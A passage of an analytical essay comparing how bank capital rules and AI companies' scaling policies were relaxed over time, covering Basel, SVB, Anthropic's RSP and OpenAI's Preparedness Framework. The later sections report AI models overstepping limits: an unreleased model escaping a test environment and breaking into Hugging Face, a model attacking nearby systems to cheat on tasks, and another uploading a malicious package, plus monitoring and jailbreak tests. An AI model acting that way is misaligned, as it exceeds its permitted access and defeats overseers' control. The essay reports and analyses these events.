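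The next relaxation, in November 2025, has no end date. Regulators replaced the fixed 5 percent requirement for parent companies with 3 percent plus half of each bank's surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the most important banks. A parent company with a 2 percent surcharge would need capital equal to 4 percent of its total exposures. With exposures of $1 trillion, its requirement under this rule would fall from $50 billion to $40 billion. The requirement for bank subsidiaries fell from 6 percent to at most 4 percent.

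Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, listed the final rule among the agencies' recent reforms in a speech published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026). Regulators argued that the old ratio no longer served as a backstop and discouraged banks from trading safe government debt. They estimated that the change would cut required capital by less than 2 percent across the parent companies, where other rules would still apply, but by more than a quarter across the subsidiaries. A narrower exemption for Treasury bonds would have directly addressed the complaint about trading, but regulators lowered the requirement for all assets, which also weakened the check on banks' models.

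### Basel III and its unfinished part

Basel III, the committee's main response to the crisis, kept the best-known number, the 8 percent minimum, but greatly tightened the rules on what counted toward it. Earlier rules had let banks meet most of the requirement with forms of capital that absorbed losses poorly. From 2010 the committee required common equity, the most reliable kind, worth 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, with a further 2.5 percent as a buffer. Banks that drew on the buffer would have to limit dividends and bonuses. Basel II had also left the 8 percent minimum unchanged, while relaxing the requirements overall.

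The committee allowed a long phase-in for the new ratios, until 2019, but investors began to judge banks by the final ratios almost at once, so the requirement started to bind within a few years. Its two main numbers remain in place, but American regulators eased the rule for measuring capital in 2019 by letting smaller banks count more of certain assets toward it, including rights to collect mortgage payments for other lenders.

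In December 2017 the committee agreed on a final package that barred banks from using their models to lower risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights for the invented bank averaged 70 percent, the bank could use its models to lower the average only to about 51 percent, and it would need capital of about 4.1 instead of 3.2. The package was due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year during the pandemic.

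The United States still has no final version of the rules. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reports the Fed's estimates that its 2023 proposal would have raised required capital by 16 percent for the affected banks, and its revised 2024 plan by 9 percent for the largest banks. In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies issued three new proposals that withdrew the 2023 plan, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), which supports the change. On December 1, 2026, Bowman testified that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but gave no date.

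Britain and the European Union responded to the American delay by postponing some of their own rules. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. The European Union applied most of the package from 2025, but in June of that year the European Commission postponed the part on trading risk for a second time, also to 2027, so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage.

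These delays resemble the cascade described earlier, except that governments are hesitating instead of firms. The Basel Committee can't force its members to adopt what they have agreed, so each member's regulators and legislators can change the date the rules take effect there. A common capital requirement helps only if members also keep to the agreed timetable.

American regulators have also changed how they measure risk in stress tests. In these tests, the Fed estimates how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses that estimate to set part of the bank's capital requirement. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 to average the results over two years and to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

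Averaging does not necessarily lower requirements over time, because it delays decreases as well as increases. But it can give a bank a year of partial relief just when its risk has grown, much as weekly averaging helped the solvent factory. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its estimated loss rises from 3 to 5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the averaged requirement reflects a loss of only 4 percent in the first year.

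### The $50 billion line

In 2010 Congress also passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law to come out of the crisis. It required the Fed to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and tougher rules on capital and liquidity (the cash a bank can raise quickly if depositors withdraw their money). In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to keep for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed loosened many of them in its "tailoring" rule of October 2019.

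Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were largely technology companies, had about $70 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and more than $200 billion two years later. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and sought new capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*), and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

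Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concluded that the tailoring approach and a shift in supervisory policy had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. The reviewers wrote that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, in a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

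Critics soon disputed this. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases instead of the 2018 law. Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 rule as a Fed governor, defended it in a speech that May and called for an independent review, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman defends regulatory ‘tailoring’*.

As vice chair, Bowman later hired the consultancy Starling to carry out such a review and presented its first findings in September 2026. Once reports that the reviewers thought supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. They blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and concluded that the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays. Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the findings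 mainly reassess three earlier government reviews.

Bowman's summary addresses only one part of the dispute, which is why supervisors were slow. Even if the 2018 law did not slow them down, the looser rules that followed it could still have left the bank with less capital and ready cash. The 2023 review and Starling's findings on the delays may be compatible, because an examiner who needs more proof to act will also feel safer waiting. A letter from Elizabeth Warren and two other senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes the 2023 review's finding that staff felt "a need to accumulate more evidence than in the past" before they acted.

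Both sides had a stake in the result. Bowman was judging the effects of a rule she had supported. In a second letter, which the Senate Banking Committee released in June, senators questioned Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, the Fed official who designed the 2019 rule. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman presented the findings. Barr wanted stricter regulation. But the Fed's inspector general also concluded that the 2019 rule was one reason supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth, according to the senators' first letter. On this evidence, the looser rules probably contributed to the failure, although bad management and slow supervision might have caused it on their own.

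The Basel rules treat government bonds as almost free of risk because governments rarely default, but the bonds can lose much of their market value when interest rates rise. Risk weights would therefore have given little warning of such losses. The Basel Committee had told supervisors in 1988 to watch for this risk.

The dispute has not stopped further loosening. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, reported that the Fed planned to raise its size thresholds again, so that banks would have to be larger before tougher standards applied. A day later, Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blamed the board's own decisions for making the collapse possible.

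### Loosening in booms and tightening after crises

These rules have roughly followed the economy. Regulators agreed on Basel II during the boom of the 2000s and on Basel III after the crash, and Congress raised the $50 billion threshold during the long expansion that followed. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, found the same pattern in ten of the best-known financial booms and busts since the eighteenth century. Governments tended to loosen rules, subsidize credit and supervise more lightly as booms grew, then tighten after the crash. Rules made after one crisis did not always survive the next boom. Just after the Senate voted on the bill that became the 2018 law, Dagher wrote in ProMarket that this was happening again.

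Dagher chose famous crises, so the study can't show how often loosening rules leads to one. This selection would leave out booms in which governments loosened rules and no crash followed, as well as countries that kept strict rules and went a decade without a crisis. The study is better evidence about politics than about the effects of regulation. It shows that even rules adopted after severe crises can weaken within a generation.

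In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee proposed an explanation for why financial rules tighten after a crisis and loosen later, a pattern he called a "regulatory sine curve". He argued that banks always have a strong interest in the rules and the money to lobby over them. The people the rules protect are numerous and unorganized, and usually pay attention only after a crash. A crisis briefly lets politicians overcome the banks' resistance. Once the public loses interest, the banks regain their advantage, often by influencing the details that regulators fill in later.

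Coffee therefore thought that reformers should pass strong laws while they can. Other legal scholars, including Roberta Romano, argued instead that laws written in a panic are often bad and should expire unless Congress renews them. If Coffee is right about the politics, expiry dates would favor the banks, because the vote on renewal would usually come after the public had stopped paying attention.

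Before 2008 few people saw a need for a strict leverage ratio on the largest banks, and those who did lacked the votes. The crisis made it possible to adopt one, as the thalidomide disaster did for stricter drug approval rules. Setting the limit earlier would have been better for taxpayers, but Coffee's argument suggests it was barely an option.

### When loosening corrects a mistake

Supporters of looser rules reply that many post-crisis limits were wrong to begin with. A $50 billion threshold covered regional banks whose failure would have done far less damage than that of a very large firm like Lehman Brothers. In June 2026 testimony, republished by BIS, Bowman argued that regulators should not force standards designed for the largest firms on community and regional banks. She also reported that many of the Fed's past warnings to banks had concerned paperwork rather than threats to their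 safety. In another speech that year, published by the Federal Reserve, she argued that the capital rules for mortgages had driven banks out of that business.

The argument that $50 billion was too low has some merit. Barney Frank, the Democratic congressman whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, agreed with it, and the 2018 law that raised the threshold passed the Senate with votes from both parties. But Frank had by then joined the board of Signature Bank, which benefited from the higher threshold and later failed, two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

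Inflation provides a rough check on how much of the change was a correction. According to EconoTimes, Bowman argues that fixed dollar thresholds become stricter as prices and the economy grow, and the Fed is preparing a proposal to adjust its own thresholds every five years. This is a fair point about small banks, since some of their thresholds have not changed in four decades. But it explains little of Congress's decision in 2018 to raise the line from $50 billion to $250 billion. American consumer prices had risen by about 15 percent since 2010, so adjusting for inflation would have raised the line to about $58 billion. Adjusting for growth in the whole economy would have raised it to just under $70 billion.

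The events of 2023 are evidence that regional banks can endanger the financial system, which weakens the case for the rest of the increase. The government treated the failure of a bank with about $200 billion in assets as a threat to the whole system and protected even its uninsured depositors. If regulators were simply correcting mistakes as they learned, one would expect them to have responded by lowering the threshold again, at least for banks that grow quickly or depend on uninsured deposits. Instead, three years later the Fed was planning to raise its thresholds.

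Basel II is easier to defend as a correction. The old risk weights were crude, and in calm years the new ones predicted bank failures better. The committee's mistake was to let banks produce the estimates themselves when they would profit from low ones. Behn and colleagues concluded in a research brief that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Simple rules also make relaxations easier to spot, as Kydland and Prescott argued.

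### Scores

| Requirement | Date set | Binding point | First relaxation | Part relaxed | Who relaxed it | Later restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I, 8% of risk-weighted assets | 1988 | About 1990, as banks prepared for 1992 | 2004, for loans | Measuring rule, through banks' models | Basel Committee and national regulators | Partly, by the limit on models agreed in 2017 |
| Basel III, 7% common equity including the buffer | 2010 | About 2012 | 2019, for smaller US banks | Measuring rule | US regulators | No |
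| Final Basel III package | 2017 | Not yet binding in the US | 2020 | Start date, by one year, then further national delays | Basel Committee, then national authorities | No |
| US enhanced leverage ratio, 5% and 6% | 2014 | About 2016 | 2018, for custody banks | Measuring rule, then number in 2025 | Congress, then regulators | Only the temporary 2020 exemption ended |
| $50 billion line | 2010 | About 2012 | 2018 | Number, to $250 billion | Congress, then the Fed | No |

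As with the exhaust limits, the binding points are estimates.

Basel I went 16 years before its first clear relaxation, the longest of the five. It was also the only one that regulators did not adopt in response to the 2008 crisis, although worries about bank lending to Latin America had helped to prompt it. This mildly supports acting before a disaster. But models that could replace the standard loan weights were not widely available in 1988, so Basel I may have lasted partly because an alternative took time to build.

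Statute protected the $50 billion threshold less than it had protected car exhaust limits. Congress set the threshold in law and raised it to $250 billion within eight years. Few voters in 2018 knew the threshold existed, whereas carmakers in the 1970s had faced a public that could see smog. Where regulators could act alone, they changed the measurement rules more readily than the minimum itself, and the 8 percent minimum set in 1988 is still in force.

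## Case history of AI companies' scaling policies

An AI company can rewrite its own scaling policy, whereas a bank has to persuade a regulator or a legislature to loosen its capital requirement. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. According to Anthropic (2026), language models were then essentially chat interfaces, so most of the limits in these policies did not restrict the companies at first. By 2026 both companies had built models that reached some of those limits.

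### Anthropic's first promises

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, by how dangerous their capabilities were. Its models in 2023 needed ASL-2 safeguards. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, which meant stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic promised that if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, it would pause training more powerful models until the safeguards caught up.

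Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined. It promised to define ASL-4 before training models that reached ASL-3. If it kept this promise, it would always write the next limit before knowing which of its models would have to meet it.

From the start, the pause had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The exception was narrow, of the kind METR and Karnofsky recommended, and ordinary commercial competition would not have triggered it.

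### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It said it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It also lengthened the usual interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six.

The same revision widened the exception for rivals, which no longer had to be rogue states. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

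The ASL-3 requirements took effect by May 2025, when Anthropic activated them for its newest model. Days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting the model weights against sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state. The standard still covered criminal groups and most other outside attackers.

This exclusion is defensible because some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and stopping a skilled one from stealing them is very hard. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic could have excluded such insiders without being suspected of adjusting the limit to fit what it had managed to build. A company may not discover which requirements it can't meet until it has to meet them, so the timing is consistent with either an honest correction or a concession to the release schedule.

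Most of the ASL-3 standard survived. To comply with it, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company considers this one of the policy's main successes and says the costs were reasonable. This is its own assessment, but a written requirement plausibly made the work more urgent. The early limit seems to have changed what Anthropic built, even though the company trimmed it just before the deadline.

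### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The levels above ASL-3 were still largely undefined, nine months after the company activated ASL-3. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left them open and had "hoped" to develop them later. It did not mention that it had once promised to do so by a certain point, or that it had removed the promise to pause.

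One reason Anthropic gave for the new version of its scaling policy was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

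When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway, so ambiguity does not explain why it could not keep its own limit. Ambiguity did weaken its case for asking other companies and governments to take similar steps. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act, but it found that governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth instead.

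The company also argued that it might be impossible to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

This is Anthropic's strongest reason, but it is an odd one for removing a pause, because Anthropic had promised to pause precisely if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. If safeguards are a year late, keeping the promise delays the company by a year. If they depend on government help that never arrives, keeping it could stop the company's progress indefinitely. In terms of the earlier worked example, the gain from relaxing the limit had grown enormously, but the penalty for breaking it had not.

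A pause might not have made anyone safer, because less careful rivals could have moved ahead. METR had raised this worry in 2023, so Anthropic could have foreseen the problem when it made its promise.

Anthropic could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this option because doing so would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Openly removing a commitment is better for outsiders than weakening it through loose definitions, because they can see that it is gone. The scoring scheme counts both as relaxations.

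Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are now in the second list. The company also promised to publish:

- a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding but will grade itself on in public
- a risk report every three to six months, including any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry
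- in certain circumstances, a review of a risk report by outside experts who see all or nearly all of the unpublished text

None of Anthropic's models required the outside review when the policy came out, although the company was already testing it. These reports should make weak safeguards easier to notice. But a company that misses a nonbinding goal has not broken a promise, so being found out does it less harm.

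Critics charged that Anthropic had turned an unconditional promise into a conditional one, which slightly overstates how firm the original was, given its exceptions. The more important change was to the default. Under the first policy, Anthropic would stop unless an emergency justified continuing, whereas under version 3.0 it continues, and a delay depends partly on whether it has a clear lead over its rivals. As with FDA's new default, this shifts the burden of proof, which at Anthropic now falls on the people who want to stop.

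### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates dangerous capabilities by level, and the highest level is Critical. The table compares the first version (OpenAI, 2023) with the second (OpenAI, 2025).

| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level in cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The same, except that "many hardened real-world critical systems" replaces all software |
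| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, which must then sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other occasions | At a stage OpenAI chooses, if it expects severe risks before release |
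| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |

(Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.)

OpenAI tightened one part of the limit by making it easier for a model to count as Critical. The old definition required the ability to break into all software, which hardly any model could do. The new one requires the ability to break into many important systems, which a very capable model might do. Under the old wording, OpenAI might have had grounds in 2026 to argue that its model fell short, although the model could still have qualified through the second half of the definition.

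The halt in the second version ends once OpenAI has specified its own standard and met it, although the word "halt" sounds stricter than anything in the first version. The first version, from 2023, named the level to which the risk had to fall and described each level. For example, a Medium risk in cybersecurity meant that a model made skilled attackers more productive, perhaps by saving them more than half their time on key tasks. The second version has no comparable description of a "sufficiently" small risk.

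Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above Medium risk and would now consider releasing High-risk ones. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards were good enough. The revision mainly removed the written test for deciding whether they were.

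OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's risk categories and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies. A model's ability to manipulate people, however strong, would therefore no longer trigger any of the framework's thresholds on its own.

In June 2025, two months after these changes, OpenAI announced extra safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI thus both loosened their policies in the spring of 2025, shortly before a demanding level came into use. This timing seems to fit the prediction that relaxations cluster around the point when a threshold starts to constrain a company. The Critical level seems to count against the prediction, because no OpenAI model approached it until 16 months after the changes.

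### Adjusting to a less careful rival

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI change its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

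The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get the same help from another. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of attempts to misuse its model, while a rival with an equally capable model blocks only 40 percent. People who want to misuse AI will turn to the rival, and OpenAI's stricter rules will mostly inconvenience its honest customers.

The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, so two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. This makes the clause safer than the cascade described earlier. But it also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer with a comparable model. In the example, OpenAI could drop from 95 percent to 41 percent and still be more protective than its rival.

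The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI judges for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful. Small increases can also add up across an industry. If ten developers each raise the risk by 2 percent, an amount each considers too small to matter, the total risk rises by about 22 percent.

The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition because it would let customers and governments see a relaxation that might otherwise happen quietly. But a rival's behavior can also affect OpenAI's decisions without triggering that acknowledgment. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI tells its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. If the group decides for this reason that weaker safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI may never need the formal clause.

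Fortune summarized the clause as saying that OpenAI was willing to release a Critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to that, but its text lets OpenAI adjust safeguards and does not let it abandon them.

The idea may have spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, as safeguards seem to have done earlier. OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic widened its own exception for rivals, and the new framework cited Anthropic's updated policy as a parallel for some of its reporting procedures. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

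### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in August 2026. By then, one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

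On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about danger as a reason not to go ahead, at least until it had added safeguards. Thiokol's managers, on the night before Challenger's launch, had wanted proof of danger before they would hold back.

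| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and paused some work on Astra |
| August 18 | Described a two-week training pause, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced changes to the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on its strongest cyber capabilities |

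The pauses did not all have the same cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of the company's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI later dated the start of this halt to the Hugging Face incident. The company would probably have stopped that training even without a Critical threshold, since it had just learned that its test environments were not secure.

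The threshold had a more specific effect on monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated its most capable models with tools such as web access. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every internal use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

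OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A rival that skipped monitoring could run a similar model about 20 percent more for the same money. OpenAI accepted the cost despite this competitive pressure.

### Whether OpenAI kept its word

Read strictly, the 2025 framework arguably required OpenAI to stop all further development of Astra on August 7. It requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI had not finished specifying them. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, which is milder than a halt.

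OpenAI can reasonably answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. For models that might soon reach that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards during development but not for a halt. By the time the company made its formal finding on September 1, it had written and applied new requirements. It probably kept to the letter of its policy, but partly because it decided when the finding took effect and which safeguards were enough.

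OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before that finding. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the run resumed only after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. This order of events is less concerning than if OpenAI had found the model Critical first and then looked for reasons to continue. But outsiders learned about the restart only afterwards, so they could not object in time.

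The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer.

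OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with known tricks for bypassing a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the company's previous model. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. The previous model tried to attack them in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did.

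These are large improvements, but the framework contains no number to compare them with. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards might catch the attacker first, so the true risk should be lower. OpenAI itself decided that the risk was low enough, two days before releasing the product.

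OpenAI justified the release in *Path to Astra* by its own safeguards, though it could have invoked its clause about less careful rivals. It restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Most paying customers were due to get the rest of the model within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Releasing the most dangerous capabilities only to trusted users would also have been acceptable under the 2023 text, which mentions this as a potentially effective safeguard.

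The process took 27 days from first warning to release. A limit that OpenAI wrote in 2023 therefore led to real spending and some delay, but not to a long stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety work. His remark suggests that the company saw some value in being known for keeping its word.

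Outside pressure was also unusually high. OpenAI had to explain a break-in at another company, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that several leading developers faced closer scrutiny after their models escaped from tests. A company under such scrutiny has more to lose by ignoring its own threshold. If Astra had reached the Critical level in a year with less outside pressure, the same policy text might have had less effect.

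### The unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. On August 18 it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios reported this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

The rewrite does not appear to have been published by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should gather before continuing a large training run. The company was then still working on a framework to codify these guidelines. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its current safeguards, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

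OpenAI has good reason to revise a policy that said so little about how to handle a Critical model. But it will now write the detailed rules while already selling a Critical model, Astra. Any requirement that Astra's safeguards fail to meet would force the company to withdraw or change the product, so it has an incentive to write requirements that Astra already meets. If it had filled in the details of the Critical standard in 2023 or 2025, it would not have known which requirements would suit it.

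The team that applies OpenAI's framework may also be changing. In 2023 OpenAI assigned a dedicated preparedness team to test models and report to the company's leaders every month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

Such policies now have some legal support, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. To comply, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it plans to keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. It can therefore still loosen those practices on its own. A legal duty to have a policy also constrains a company less than a legal limit would, because the company chooses most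 of what the policy requires.

### A delay without a pause commitment

During the Astra episode, Anthropic was the company that did not slow down at first. According to Axios, it said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Three months later, it also slowed down.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety projects. Anthropic also postponed some product launches, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for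 safety work* (2026). Gangwar (2026) notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

Nothing in the company's policy is known to have required any of this. Amodei said the delay was an attempt to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not a response to a particular incident (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A defender of version 3.0 could point out that Anthropic still slowed down after giving up its promise to pause, and did so at a time it chose because a delay seemed useful.

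The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a setback for the sake of safety. Six weeks is a meaningful loss in a race this fast, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only 11 days before the announcement.

The delay is weaker evidence that the old commitment was unnecessary. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait until its safeguards were adequate, however long that took. The reported plan sets a January start date but doesn't require Anthropic to reach any particular level of security or alignment first. If the work is unfinished by then, Anthropic can extend the delay or begin training without contradicting its announcement. Outsiders also can't check how firm the November start date was.

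The delay is also narrow. It applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), and it does not affect models already on sale. By contrast, the 2023 promise would have stopped the training of more powerful models for as long as necessary. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

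Amodei also asked for laws that would block companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do on its own. Under a law, domestic rivals would have to stop too, which would remove the main objection to that promise, and Anthropic could no longer amend the limit itself.

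Public pressure probably played a part. Ortutay notes that calls for a slowdown had grown after several models appeared to evade human instructions, and Gangwar mentions that an Anthropic model had uploaded a malicious package to a real public software library. But Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down, and a company that asks this of its rivals looks more credible if it slows down first.

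### Scores

| Limit | Date set | Binding point | First relaxation | Part relaxed | Who relaxed it | Later restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | September 2023 | By May 2025 | October 2024 | Measuring rule, through less frequent tests, then the security standard in May 2025 | Anthropic | No |
| Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance | September 2023 | Before May 2025, as ASL-3 models approached | October 2024 | Every part, by repeal | Anthropic | No |
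| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Not clearly reached before its removal | October 2024 | Consequence, through a wider exception, then repeal in February 2026 | Anthropic | No, although it chose to delay a run in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical level | December 2023 | August 2026 | April 2025 | Measuring rule and consequence, with a stricter definition in cybersecurity | OpenAI | No |

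Anthropic set its ASL-3 requirements about 20 months before they began to bind, and OpenAI set its Critical level about 32 months before it began to bind. None of the four limits kept all its parts. The companies first relaxed each limit before it began to bind, whereas Basel I was already constraining banks when regulators first relaxed it. Counting only what happened after the limits began to bind would make these policies look much more resistant to relaxation than they were.

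The AI companies could change their limits sooner than carmakers could in the 1970s because they needed nobody else's consent. The carmakers had to go through the EPA, the courts and Congress, which left a public record and gave their opponents time to respond. Anthropic could narrow its security standard days before it had to comply with it.

The limits that most clearly constrained the companies were the ones they could meet. Anthropic built ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI made Astra ready for release within a month. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it began to think the next safeguards might not be feasible. As with nitrogen oxides in the 1970s, feasibility seems to be a better explanation than adoption date for which limits survived. But carmakers eventually had to meet the original nitrogen oxide limit because Congress restored it, and no outside body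 has yet restored a promise that an AI company abandoned.

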